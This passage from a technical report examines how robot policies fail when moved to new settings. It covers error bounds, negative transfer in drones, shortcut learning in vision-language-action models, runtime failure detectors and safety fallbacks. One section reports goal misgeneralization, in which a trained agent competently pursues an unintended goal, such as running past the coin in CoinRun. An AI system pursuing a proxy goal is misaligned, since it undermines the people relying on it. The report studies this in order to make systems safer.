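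Phase 2 of TIAMAT could measure transfer more directly. The organisers will choose the terrain and limit preparation to eight hours, so the teams can't spend months fitting their robots to the site. To show that transfer caused any success, they would also need to run a robot without the source training under the same limits and report every human intervention.

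## Why transferred skills fail

A robot can do well in every source test and still fail in the target setting. Sometimes it makes the same kinds of mistakes more often because its inputs have changed. In other cases, the policy learned something that happened to work in training but doesn't work elsewhere. More target data may fix one of these failures but not the other.

### A limit on error in a new setting

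Learning theory puts a limit on how much worse a trained model can do after its surroundings change. The best-known version comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It applies to models that sort inputs into two classes, such as the search robot's person detector. Leaving out an allowance for limited samples, it is:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d(S, T) + λ

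Here h is the detector, and ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the shares of source and target images it gets wrong. The divergence d measures how much the two sets of images differ. λ is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single model of the same type could reach.

Suppose the detector is wrong on 3% of building images, half the divergence is 0.15, and λ is 0.02. Then 0.03 + 0.15 + 0.02 = 0.20, so the detector gets at most 20% of the forest images wrong. The true error rate could be 5%. If the three terms add up to more than 1, the bound is useless.

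The proof compares the detector with the best single model, h*. In the forest, the detector can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. By the definition of d, the rate at which any two models disagree changes by at most ½d between the buildings and the forest. In the buildings, the detector and h* disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which happens at a rate of at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). The detector's error in the forest is therefore at most ε_S(h) + ½d + λ, where λ is the sum of h*'s errors in the buildings and the forest.

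Engineers can estimate d roughly without labels by training a second classifier to tell building images from forest images. If its error rate on an even mix of the two is e, d is about 2(1 − 2e). An error rate of 42.5% gives d = 0.30, the value in the example. In practice, such a classifier would hardly ever confuse a corridor with a forest. d/2 would then be close to 1, so the bound is more informative for a move to a similar building than to a forest.

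The last term, λ, is harder to measure because it includes a model's error in the forest, which nobody can calculate without labelled forest images. Suppose another classifier decides whether the robot can walk through whatever is in front of it. In the buildings, upright green shapes were artificial hedges on solid frames, and in the forest they are tall grass. If the images look alike, the measured divergence is small, but a model that is right about the hedges is wrong about the grass. If λ were 0.40 instead of 0.02, the limit would rise from 20% to 58%, and nobody could detect the increase from the unlabelled images.

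The bound also assumes that the detector's answers don't affect which forest images it receives. That is true for photographs a drone took last week, but not for a robot that acts on its own answers. A divergence that engineers measured before the run therefore doesn't account for the places the robot reaches because of its mistakes.

### How small errors compound

Suppose the search robot chooses 1,000 footholds during a run and, on familiar ground, each choice has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being bad. If the errors are independent, the chance of a run with no bad foothold is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

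What happens after the first mistake matters more. If the robot recovers at once, it takes one bad step per run on average. In the worst case, the first bad step leaves it in a position unlike anything in its training, such as half in a ditch, and every later step is bad too. With an error rate ε and T steps, the expected number of bad steps B then has this limit:

B ≤ ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

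A first mistake at step 1 spoils all T steps, a first mistake at step 2 spoils T − 1, and so on. A run of 100 steps has about 5 bad steps and a run of 1,000 has about 368, so making the run ten times longer produces about 75 times as many.

Real robots fall between these two cases. The walking student policy described earlier was trained to recover from its own mistakes, unlike a policy trained only on an expert's successful runs. A short demonstration may not reveal the difference.

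### Measuring the transfer gap

If engineers could measure the transfer gap in advance, they could decide whether to reuse a policy before risking a robot on it. With enough data from both settings, they can calculate a divergence. A common choice is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

P and Q are the two distributions, and pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of the data in category i. If half the forest images contain vegetation and only 10% of the building images do, the divergence of the forest from the buildings is 0.51, using natural logarithms. In the other direction it is 0.37.

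Jaquier and colleagues list several such measures for the environment, including the one in the bound above. For the sim-to-real gap, researchers can also compare a simulated robot's path with the path that a motion-capture system records. To cover all three elements of a transfer, they suggest a weighted sum:

G = w₁G_R + w₂G_D + w₃G_T

G_R, G_D and G_T are the gaps in robot, environment and task, and the weights set how much each gap counts. The formula is a proposal for future work. Jaquier and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have no agreed measure of the gap between two tasks or two robots, and they don't explain how to choose the weights. Fixed weights would also miss interactions between the gaps. For instance, extra mass on a robot may matter little on concrete but a great deal on mud.

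Cody, Adams and Beling (2021), in *Empirically Measuring Transfer Distance for System Design and Operation*, tested a measure of transfer distance on real equipment. A classifier used pressure, acceleration and other sensor readings to tell whether a hydraulic actuator was healthy or damaged, and it was right 98% of the time. After the actuator was rebuilt, the classifier did only slightly better than guessing. Transfer learning raised its accuracy to almost 90%.

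The Hellinger distance, used to measure the change, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Readings from the healthy actuator had shifted by 0.22 and those from the damaged one by 0.54. A machine in service produces almost only healthy readings, so a team relying on them would badly underestimate the gap. A search robot would have the same problem, with hours of normal walking on record and very few falls. The estimates also needed at least 300 to 350 samples to stabilize.

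In another experiment, a network learned to recognise aircraft in overhead images of Southern California. It reached nearly 98% accuracy there and nearly 85% on images of Northern California. The measured distance averaged 5.60 between two southern samples and 5.97 between a southern and a northern one, so a 7% increase in distance came with about seven times as many errors. Cody and colleagues suggest that operators could use such distances for go or no-go decisions before a mission. Operators would first have to learn how distance relates to error for their own network, which takes labelled data from several places.

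Their argument about design is more convincing. Since target data may be too scarce for any algorithm to adapt, they want engineers to limit the change. For the actuator, that could mean stricter rules on fastener tightness and sensor placement after a rebuild. A search team could mount the same camera at the same height and angle on every robot. This works only for the parts of the gap that engineers control, which don't include the forest.

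### Negative transfer

*To Share or Not to Share?* (Sorocky, Zhou and Schoellig, 2020) reports negative transfer in small drones. Each drone had an ordinary controller that flew it along a given path, with some lag. A neural network called the inverse module learned to compensate by changing the path given to the controller. If a drone tended to cut its curves short, for example, the module would give the controller a wider curve. The researchers ran modules from five source drones, two of them simulated, on a 36-gram Crazyflie.

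On a Crazyflie drone, modules from a slightly lighter Crazyflie and a Crazyflie simulator reduced path-following error by 74% on average. The other three modules came from two larger drone models, about 14 times as heavy, and a simulator of one of them. With these modules, the Crazyflie flew less accurately than with no module in 12 of 15 combinations of module and test path. The large drones respond slowly, so their modules exaggerate each request. The more nimble Crazyflie followed the exaggerated requests closely and overshot.

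A simplified model shows why the direction of transfer matters. Suppose each drone approaches its requested position with a time constant τ, like the motor in the racing drone's simulator. With the source's module, the target's error becomes:

e_new = (1 − τₛ/τₜ) e_old

If the source has a time constant of 0.3 seconds and the target 0.1, transfer multiplies the error by −2, doubling its size. In the opposite direction, it multiplies the error by two thirds, reducing it by a third. Transfer helps whenever the source's time constant is less than twice the target's. On one test path, the module from the heaviest drone raised the Crazyflie's error in sideways motion by 13%, while the Crazyflie's module lowered the heavy drone's by 9%. A measure of the gap that gives the same number in both directions can't capture this difference.

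Sorocky and colleagues could tell in advance which modules were safe. They had every drone fly simple back-and-forth movements with its ordinary controller, then calculated an upper limit on the error after transfer. The limit guaranteed an improvement for the two similar sources and for none of the others. The tests needed 209 seconds of data from the Crazyflie, about half the amount needed to train a new module from scratch, so the saving in data was modest. The theory also assumes linear behaviour, and a legged robot sliding on mud doesn't behave linearly.

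In Sorocky, Zhou and Schoellig's earlier *Experience Selection Using Dynamics Similarity for Efficient Multi-Source Transfer Learning Between Robots* (2020), the system kept learning from the Crazyflie's latest 50 data points during flight. The most similar source reduced the error by 67.2% on average over 15 hand-drawn paths. Even the least similar source reduced it by 12.3% on average, though it could still do worse than no module. The two studies used different paths, but they suggest that a little learning on the target robot can offset much of the harm from a badly chosen source.

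Jaquier and colleagues think that the lower levels of a robot's control are probably the most prone to negative transfer, because what a robot learns there is most specific to its body.

### Reliance on incidental cues

A policy can learn anything that predicts the right action in its training data, including patterns its designers never noticed. If everyone in a search robot's training exercises wore an orange vest, its detector could score perfectly by looking for orange.

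In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for such shortcuts in vision-language-action models. They began with LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks on which many models succeed more than 90% of the time, and changed one aspect of the tasks at a time. The table gives success rates for three of the ten models they tested, and the average drop across all ten.

| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-FAST | Average loss, ten models |
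|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.1% | 94.2% | 85.5% | – |
| Camera viewpoint | 59.7% | 15.8% | 66.4% | 62 points |
| Arm's starting pose | 37.2% | 6.6% | 24.8% | 60 points |
| Sensor noise | 76.7% | 79.4% | 75.8% | 40 points |
| Object layout | 77.1% | 70.4% | 70.3% | 30 points |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% | 73.0% | 30 points |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 61.0% | 63.3% | 25 points |
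| Background | 92.4% | 78.5% | 67.7% | 23 points |

Some of the changes that Fei and colleagues call modest seem fairly large. The camera could move to twice its original distance or swing as much as 75 degrees around the scene. A person might find some of these views awkward too.

The follow-up tests are better evidence of shortcuts. Five of the models did only slightly worse with unfamiliar objects added to the scene, but moving the object that the arm was supposed to pick up sharply reduced success. The models had apparently learned where the object usually was, and relied on that more than on recognising it.

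A camera on the robot arm's wrist made a large difference. After the outside camera moved, the version of OpenVLA-OFT with a wrist camera succeeded in 59.7% of tasks, compared with 16.8% for the version without one. The wrist camera travels with the arm, so its view of the object changes less. Three models still succeeded in 43% to 67% of tasks when the researchers blacked out the outside camera. This supports the case for limiting change through design, since the wrist camera reduces the gap before any further training.

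In tests with two changes at once, OpenVLA-OFT consistently did worse than it would have if the changes had acted independently. For example, if one change alone left 80% of the successes and another left 70%, independent effects would leave 56%. A new mission usually changes the light, the ground and the objects together, so tests that vary one thing at a time will probably overestimate how well a robot will do. The result is also a reason not to measure the transfer gap by adding up its parts.

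### Forgetting after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can fix the robot's behaviour in the target and damage it in the source. Suppose the search robot's foot height in centimetres is:

height = a + b·s

s is 1 when the camera sees vegetation and 0 otherwise. After training in buildings, a = 10 and b = 0, so the robot always lifts its feet 10 cm. In the forest it needs 25 cm. Training on forest data alone raises a and b equally, because both have the same effect on the error whenever s = 1. The result is a = 17.5 and b = 7.5. The robot now lifts its feet 25 cm in the forest, as it should, but 17.5 cm in buildings, where it used to lift them 10 cm.

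The values a = 10 and b = 15 suit both places, but nothing in the forest data favours them. Training would have found them if engineers had mixed some building data into the fine-tuning. A real network has millions or billions of weights that serve several skills at once, so the same thing can happen in many parts of the network.

Jaquier and colleagues cite preliminary work from 2018 in which meta-learned models became significantly worse at their original tasks as they adapted. A loss like the 11.4 points that Singh and colleagues reported for low-rank adapters would matter to a unit that moves between towns and forests, and testing only in the forest wouldn't reveal it.

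### Competence with the wrong goal

The failures described so far mostly make a robot clumsy or inaccurate. A policy can also keep its skill and use it for something its designers didn't want. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) showed this with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past it to the end, still avoiding the obstacles.

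In training, getting the coin and reaching the end earned the same reward, because both led to the same place. The agent learned behaviour that fitted the second goal. Nobody could have discovered this from its training scores, however many levels it played.

Vision-language-action models can fail in a similar way. Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction, and OpenVLA-OFT's success on one group of tasks, which involved picking up different objects, hardly changed. They then asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce in place of alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the arm still tended to go for the original object. The model largely made little use of the instructions, which also explains why rewording them did so little harm in the table above.

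For a search robot, this type of failure may be worse than a fall, because a fall is obvious. A robot that learned to look for orange vests could cross difficult ground for an hour, find an orange tent and report a casualty, while its walking, mapping and obstacle avoidance all looked excellent.

### When an opponent chooses the change

As described earlier, an opponent can look for the conditions that a robot handles worst, which natural variation doesn't do. If e stands for the conditions the robot meets and L(π, e) for its loss with policy π, natural variation gives an average loss:

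E_{e∼p(e)} [ L(π, e) ]

An opponent who can choose among a set of conditions 𝓔 aims for the worst one:

max over e in 𝓔 of L(π, e)

If a person detector fails on one body posture in 50, and people take up all the postures equally often, it misses 2% of people. But someone who knows which posture defeats it can evade it every time. That posture isn't hard to find, since 50 random attempts have a 64% chance of including it.

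The US Marines who somersaulted past a surveillance system, in the exercise described earlier, found conditions of this kind. Ordinary pedestrians almost never somersault, so the system's good record with them was no evidence that it would detect people who did. Cody and colleagues point out that an adversary can also change how vehicles look to exploit a system's dependence on its training data. Measuring the gap in advance doesn't help much against an opponent who can change the conditions afterward.

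An opponent's options are limited. In the LIBERO-Plus tests, the arm's starting pose was one of the most damaging changes, but an opponent usually can't set a robot's joints. An opponent could still move objects, block a path or alter the lighting, so designers can concentrate on changes like these, though they are unlikely to think of all of them.

### How far broader training helps

More varied training is the usual remedy proposed for such failures, but it helped unevenly when Fei and colleagues tested it. They fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs in varied scenes, and overall success on their full benchmark of 10,030 tasks rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. Success rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with a changed camera viewpoint and from 78.6% to 89.3% with sensor noise, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with a changed starting pose.

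The large gain for the camera supports the reply. But the same software generated both the training and test scenes, so the result only shows how much variety helps when engineers already know what kind of change to expect. The results for the starting pose show that variety may not be enough even then.

Newer models have improved on these results. *RoboSeed* (2026) tested a model trained only on the original LIBERO tasks. The model succeeded in 96.75% of those and 80.03% of the changed ones. On one group of tasks, its success rate fell from 100% over 500 attempts to 83.4%. The model in *ΔWAM* (2026) succeeded in 98.2% of the original tasks and 87.8% of the changed ones, slightly ahead of π0.5 at 85.7%. It reached 96.2% with a changed starting pose, which had been the worst weakness of many 2025 models. Changed viewpoints and large rearrangements of the scene remain unsolved, according to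 the paper. It also reports that the model achieved these results without the large-scale pretraining on robot data that several competitors had, which suggests that broader data aren't the only way to make a policy more robust.

The results look worse when measured by failure rates. The model in *RoboSeed* failed about six times as often on the changed tasks as on the original ones, the model in *ΔWAM* almost seven times as often, and OpenVLA-OFT, in 2025, about ten times as often. All of these tests took place in simulation, and the developers of the newer models could read in advance which seven kinds of change the benchmark contains. Developers have no such list for a robot working in an unfamiliar place. Success rates were far lower in the real-world RoboColosseum trials, although many of those tasks were harder.

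Broader training helps least when the extra data contain the same misleading pattern. More levels with the coin at the far end would not have taught the CoinRun agent to seek the coin itself. Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in even a small share of the training levels made the failure less common. The equivalent for the search robot would be exercises in which some people wear no vest and some orange objects aren't people. Engineers can do this only for patterns they have thought of, and an opponent can look for the ones they missed.

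## Detecting unfamiliar conditions and keeping the robot safe

Even a broadly trained robot will eventually meet something on a new mission that its training didn't cover. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) treats this as inevitable outside controlled conditions and argues for monitoring that gives early signs of failure. A runtime monitor watches a system in operation and triggers a fallback when conditions or behaviour look unsafe.

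Suppose the search robot walks out of the trees onto wet clay above a stream. Its software has to detect that the conditions are unfamiliar and assess whether the next action is still safe. If it isn't, the software has to switch to a simpler controller that stops the robot or takes it back to firm ground. Most of the research below concerns detection and assessment, which is consistent with the empty safety-and-recovery row in the survey by Domae and colleagues.

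### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

A learned policy turns each observation into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, before it chooses an action. One way to detect trouble is to compare the current embedding with stored ones. *SAFE* (2025) tests several detectors of this kind, which compute:

s = d(e, E_succ) − d(e, E_fail)

e is the current embedding, and E_succ and E_fail are the embeddings from earlier successful and failed runs. The distance d can be the average distance to the few nearest stored examples. A high score means that the situation looks more like past failures than past successes. If engineers have no recorded failures, they can use the first term alone, which measures only unfamiliarity.

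Comparing every new embedding with every stored one is slow. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, measured a detector that needed about 3 gigabytes of memory. It took 369 milliseconds per step without a graphics processor, when each step of the policy lasted only 400. A cheaper method keeps only the average μ of the stored embeddings and a matrix Σ that describes their spread:

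d = √((e − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e − μ))

For a single reading, the Mahalanobis distance is the number of standard deviations between the reading and the average. If the robot's body tilt normally has a standard deviation of 2 degrees, a tilt 6 degrees from the average has a distance of 3.

In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) detect unfamiliar observations with two networks. The first has fixed random weights. They train the second to reproduce the first network's outputs on observations from successful runs. The second network is not trained on unfamiliar observations, so its error on them tends to be larger.

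An ensemble is a group of models that engineers train separately for the same job, usually from different random starting weights. Their disagreement about an input x serves as the warning:

u(x) = (1/M) Σₘ ‖fₘ(x) − f̄(x)‖²

M is the number of models, fₘ(x) is the prediction of model m, and f̄(x) is the average prediction. The models tend to agree on familiar inputs because they learned from similar data, but that data constrains their predictions less on unfamiliar inputs.

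But the models can all be wrong in the same way. If five models trained in buildings all predict that a foot will stop at the surface of the clay, their predictions match even though the foot sinks 8 cm. Cao and Bansal (2026) warn in *When World Models Lie* that disagreement can stay small even when a world model's predictions differ from what the robot then observes.

### Telling unfamiliar from unsafe

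Römer and colleagues add a second test, of how uncertain the policy is about what to do, because a robot that stopped at every unfamiliar tree would never finish a search. They draw many possible action sequences from the policy for the same observation and measure how scattered they are. If half the sequences pass a tree on the left and half on the right, they form two clear plans, which is harmless. If the sequences point everywhere, there is no clear plan. The variance could be large in both cases, so they use entropy, which is lower when the actions form a few tight groups.

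Their monitor raises an alarm only when the observations are unfamiliar and the actions are uncertain, both over a short period. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) instead raises an alarm if either of its two detectors fires. Suppose each detector catches 80% of unsafe runs and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, and their errors are independent. Requiring both to fire reduces false alarms to 1% of safe runs but catches only 64% of unsafe ones. Raising an alarm when either fires catches 96% of unsafe runs but wrongly flags 19% of safe ones.

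A monitor can also examine the proposed action. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to predict the situation an action will lead to, then estimates the risk of failure there before the robot acts. This could stop the search robot before it steps onto the clay, if the network has learned roughly how clay behaves.

### Choosing the alarm threshold

Conformal prediction sets the threshold for an alarm from recorded runs. In the simplest version, engineers collect n successful runs, note the highest score in each, and sort these scores from lowest to highest. For a false-alarm rate of at most α, they set the threshold at the k-th score, where:

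k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. With 99 runs and α = 5%, k is 95. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to fall in any of 100 places among the old ones. Only five of those places lie above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, which gives the coverage guarantee that at least 95% of new successful runs stay within the threshold.

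The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures. It holds for any distribution of scores, even if the detector produces random numbers. A 5% false-alarm target requires at least 19 successful runs. Podolinsky and colleagues had only 12 to 14 for each threshold in their physical tests, so they couldn't set a target below about 7%.

The main assumption is exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the old runs and the new one is equally likely. A new mission breaks this assumption. Suppose the threshold calibrated on building runs is 0.6, but the search robot's score reaches 0.7 on every successful forest run because moss makes its legs move differently. The alarm then goes off on every successful run, although the nominal false-alarm rate is still 5%. Recalibrating would fix this, but the team would first need a set of successful forest runs.

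*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati et al., 2026) adds altered runs, for example with extra objects or reworded instructions, to the training and calibration data to prepare for the change. On a physical arm running π0-FAST, this raised the detector's F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are real, from 0.75 to 0.81. With π0, the score rose from 0.41 to 0.54, but a rule that flagged every run would have scored 0.73 because more than half the runs failed. The detector's scores are averages over a wide range of thresholds, including impractical ones, but they still suggest that the π0 detector wasn't ready for use.

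### Failure detectors on new tasks

*SAFE* trains a small network on a policy's internal embeddings from both successful and failed runs, then tests it on tasks left out of training. The main measure is ROC-AUC, the probability that a failed run scores higher than a successful one. Chance is 50% and a perfect score is 100%. In simulation, the better version averaged 78% on new tasks. On a physical Franka arm, no detector exceeded 64% on new tasks. One distance-based detector fell from 80% on familiar tasks to 60% on new ones, and a version of the two-network method scored 46%, slightly below chance. *SAFE* suggests that the physical tasks were more varied, so their failures had less in common.

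An alarm also has to come in time. *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) points out that *SAFE* labels every moment of a failed run as a failure, including the start, when the robot was still behaving normally. It argues that this makes alarms come too early or too late. The FailureSpot detector learns first from suspicious patterns in the policy's actions, such as freezing or a sudden change of plan, and then from a few runs in which people marked when the failure began. The paper reports better results than *SAFE*, but Podolinsky and colleagues found the detector much worse on the new tasks of LIBERO-X, a simulated robot-arm benchmark. Their comparison isn't conclusive either, because they had to write their own version of FailureSpot from the paper.

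Podolinsky and colleagues trained their detector, VLA-TuG, only on the part of each failed run before the failure, so that it would learn the warning signs. They ran 14 experiments on LIBERO-X, each with some tasks held back. In this table, "caught" means that the alarm came no later than the failure:

| Threshold method and false-alarm target | False alarms, familiar tasks | Failures caught, familiar tasks | False alarms, new tasks | Failures caught, new tasks |
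|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard conformal, 10% | 9.3% | 53.4% | 15.6% | 35.3% |
| Standard conformal, 20% | 19.2% | 72.9% | 37.2% | 61.8% |
| Standard conformal, 30% | 28.6% | 83.1% | 56.9% | 77.3% |
| Joint method, 20% (7 of 14 experiments) | 10.4% | 58.1% | 15.5% | 37.0% |
| Joint method, 30% (7 of 14 experiments) | 15.2% | 68.2% | 24.5% | 50.6% |

With the standard method, the false alarm rate was close to the target on familiar tasks but well above it on new ones. At the 20% target, the rate nearly doubled on new tasks, and the detector also caught fewer failures.

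Podolinsky and colleagues recommend the joint method, which accepts a threshold only if the calibration data support both a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum detection rate, with 90% confidence. Otherwise it gives no threshold. On new tasks, its results at the 20% target were almost the same as the standard method's at 10%. Both methods use the same scores, so the joint method seems mainly to set a stricter threshold. It may be more useful when it gives no threshold, since the team then learns before deployment that the detector isn't good enough. At a 10% target, it gave no threshold in any of the 14 experiments.

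A failure counts as caught even if the alarm comes in the same step, which leaves no time to react. Gemini, an AI model, identified the failure times from the videos. Moving these times one or two seconds later changed the overall results only slightly.

On a physical arm, the results were again much weaker. Podolinsky and colleagues scored early detection on a scale where 100 is perfect and flagging runs at random from the start would give 20. On new tasks, VLA-TuG scored 25.8 and a version of *SAFE* scored 25.1. These detectors are probably useful for tasks like those they were calibrated on, but the physical tests don't support relying on them in a new mission.

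### False alarms and the operator's trust

Even a detector with good error rates can produce mostly false alarms if failures are rare. Suppose 2% of a robot's episodes are unsafe, and its detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. In 10,000 episodes:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Safe | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

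Only 180 of the 670 alarms are real, or about 27%. The general formula is:

P(unsafe | alarm) = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

π is the share of episodes that are unsafe, D is the detection rate and F is the false-alarm rate. For half the alarms to be real at the same detection rate, F would have to fall to about 1.8%. For nine in ten, it would have to fall to 0.2%, and a conformal threshold that strict needs about 500 successful calibration runs.

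Published figures can hide this problem, because researchers test detectors on policies that fail often. In the LIBERO-X data, about 58% of episodes failed, and 74% of VLA-TuG's alarms on new tasks were real with the standard threshold at the 20% target. If only 2% of episodes were unsafe, 3% to 5% of the alarms would be real at the same error rates, depending on how many failures the detector caught late.

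An operator told that a detector "catches 90% of failures" may expect most alarms to be real. In the worked example, about one operator in five would get five false alarms before the first real one. If operators then ignored half the alarms, the share of unsafe episodes they acted on would fall from 90% to 45%, with no change in the detector.

Thorpe's *Learning for Autonomy* cites a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley on the misuse and disuse of automation. Misuse means relying on an automated aid too much, and disuse means neglecting it, often because of false alarms. Both could happen on one mission if a search team dismissed the alarms it got but still treated silence as proof of safety. In the example, only 0.2% of episodes without an alarm are unsafe, but that figure depends on a detection rate that may not hold in the forest.

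A monitor can be useful even when most of its alarms are false. If the operator can check each alarm in ten seconds on a video feed, three false alarms for every real one may be acceptable. But if each alarm stops the robot and sends someone into the woods, the team will probably switch the monitor off. Designers can reduce the burden by matching the response to the strength of the evidence, for example by slowing the robot at a low threshold and stopping it only at a high one.

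### Handing over to a simpler controller

Runtime assurance pairs the learned policy with a simpler backup controller and a switch. Engineers verify, by proof or thorough testing, that the backup keeps the robot safe if it takes over in any state within a certain set. The policy stays in control while the robot is well inside that set. When the policy's next action would take the robot outside it, the switch gives control to the backup. The engineers do not have to verify the policy itself, which may have billions of weights.

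Suppose the search robot's backup simply brakes before a drop. It has to take over at a distance of at least:

d = vt + v²/(2μg)

v is the robot's speed, t the delay before braking starts, μ the friction coefficient and g the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². At 2 metres per second, with a delay of 0.1 seconds and a coefficient of 0.8 for dry concrete, the distance is 0.46 metres. On wet clay with a coefficient of 0.2, it is 1.22 metres. If the switch still uses the value for concrete, the robot will reach the edge of the bank at about 1.7 metres per second. The proof was correct, but for a different surface.

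If engineers assumed very slippery ground everywhere, with a friction coefficient of 0.1, the backup would take control 2.2 metres before a drop, so the robot would rarely be able to move quickly along a narrow path on a bank. This safety margin reduces performance, much as domain randomisation over a wide range of friction does.

A control barrier function limits actions continuously instead of switching between controllers. Engineers define a function h(x) of the robot's state x that is zero or more when the state is safe and negative when it isn't. The software then allows only actions that satisfy:

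ḣ ≥ −αh

ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive constant that has nothing to do with the false-alarm rate. The robot may approach the limit of the safe set, but more and more slowly, and at h = 0 it can't go any further. If the policy's action breaks the rule, the software uses the closest action that satisfies it.

To keep the search robot at least a metre from the edge, engineers could set h to its distance from the edge minus one metre. With α = 0.5 per second, the robot may approach at up to 1 metre per second when it is 3 metres away and 0.5 when it is 2 metres away. At 1 metre, it must stop approaching. If the policy outputs an approach speed of 0.8 metres per second, the software leaves it unchanged at 3 metres and cuts it to 0.5 at 2 metres.

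To calculate ḣ, the software needs a model of how the state responds to an action:

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u

u is the action, f describes how the state changes by itself, and g describes the effect of the action. A heavier load changes both functions, and a slippery slope adds a sideways slide that f may not include. The software also has to know where the edge is. If undergrowth hides it and the map places it 1.2 metres too far away, the robot will try to stop 20 cm beyond the real edge. A control barrier function therefore offers little protection against the very changes that a new mission brings, unless the model changes too.

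Some safety filters use a world model to learn a safety value, a number that indicates whether the robot can still avoid failure from a given state. Cao and Bansal warn that if the world model is wrong, its errors carry over to the safety value, which can be overconfident. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) adds an ensemble of models to such a filter and uses conformal prediction to set a threshold for their disagreement, but this may not help when all the models make the same mistake.

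Cao and Bansal instead measure how far the world model's recent predictions were from what the robot then observed. Their filter considers every state within a radius r of the current estimate ẑ and uses the worst safety value:

V_safe = min over z with ‖z − ẑ‖ ≤ r of V(z)

Larger errors widen the radius and make the robot more cautious. In simulation and on hardware, the filter significantly reduced failures compared with earlier filters, and the robots still completed their tasks. But it can respond only after a prediction has gone wrong, which may be soon enough for ground that gradually softens but not for a hidden drop. DARPA's LINC programme similarly aimed to recalculate what a damaged machine could still do safely.

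### Recovering, and when stopping is dangerous

After a safe stop, the robot still has to recover. When VLA-TuG raised an alarm, Podolinsky and colleagues paused a simulated arm and chose a correction based on the predicted type of failure. For a likely missed grasp they moved the gripper sideways, and for a likely wrong destination they nudged it towards the right one, then let the policy continue. They show examples where this worked but didn't measure how often it did. On new simulated tasks, a robot that relied on the detector would usually apply the wrong correction, because the detector's first guess at the type of failure was right only 20% to 26% of the time, averaged over the types. Always guessing the most common type would score 14% on the same measure.

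*SAFE* assumes that after an alarm the robot either gives up the task or lets a person take over. Giving up is usually harmless for an arm at a table, but stopping can be dangerous elsewhere:

| Situation | Danger of stopping | Possible fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-wing drone in flight | It needs forward speed to stay in the air | Circle at a safe height, then land at a site chosen in advance |
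| Drone with rotors | Hovering drains the battery | Return while there is enough charge |
| Legged robot in a stream | The current may push it over | Go back to the last firm ground |
| Ground vehicle under threat | It stays exposed and may block vehicles behind it | Continue slowly to a safer place on a route already checked |

False alarms matter more when stopping is costly. Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, H the harm from ignoring a real one, and S the harm from stopping. If stopping prevents all of H, it is the better choice when:

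pH > S

With the 27% from the worked example, stopping is worthwhile if the harm it does, S, is less than about a quarter of H, the harm from ignoring a real alarm. For the search robot on level ground, S is a few lost minutes. For an aircraft that would have to make an emergency landing in trees, S may be almost as large as H. A milder response makes more sense there, such as climbing and circling while the software checks the aircraft's sensors.

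Every alternative to stopping requires working equipment, and some also require passable terrain. A drone can't return to base if the fault is in its navigation, and a legged robot can't retrace its steps if the bank has collapsed. Designers therefore need several fallbacks that don't all depend on the same sensor or computer. The safety pilots on the X-62A were a fallback that didn't depend on the learned software.

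A remote operator can serve as a fallback only while communications work, and even then needs time to take over. If the operator needs ten seconds to understand the situation, a robot moving at one metre per second travels ten metres in that time unless it slows down by itself.

Once the robot loses its link, nobody can correct it, so people have to make the important decisions in advance. They can set how long it should wait for the link to return, where it should go afterwards, which areas it must not enter and when it should end the mission. Suppose a drone is eight minutes' flight from base with 15 minutes of battery left when it loses contact, and its operators want three minutes in reserve. It can wait four minutes before it has to turn back.

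While radio contact is lost, an operator can try another radio or move a relay closer. If the robot is following a simple plan written in advance, the operator can also work out where it should be and keep people away from its route. The team can search that route if the robot doesn't arrive. A learned policy that chose its own way home might find a better path, but the team would have much less idea where to look.

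## Testing and approving a military system after it has been adapted

An approval covers one version of a system doing specified jobs under specified conditions. Testers state those conditions as an operating envelope, the range in which they have tested the system and approved it for use. The search robot's envelope might be dry floors, stairs up to 18 cm high, slopes up to 15 degrees and loads up to 5 kg. If its unit adapts it overnight for use in a forest, the tests behind its approval may no longer predict how it will behave.

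### Three kinds of change

The unit may send the robot to the forest with its software unchanged. The walking policy then responds to any input as it did in the approval tests, but it receives different inputs. A slope of 20 degrees is outside the envelope, so the approval doesn't cover the robot there. People can easily overlook this because the version number is the same. Rapid motor adaptation, despite its name, also counts as unchanged software because its networks stay fixed while the robot walks.

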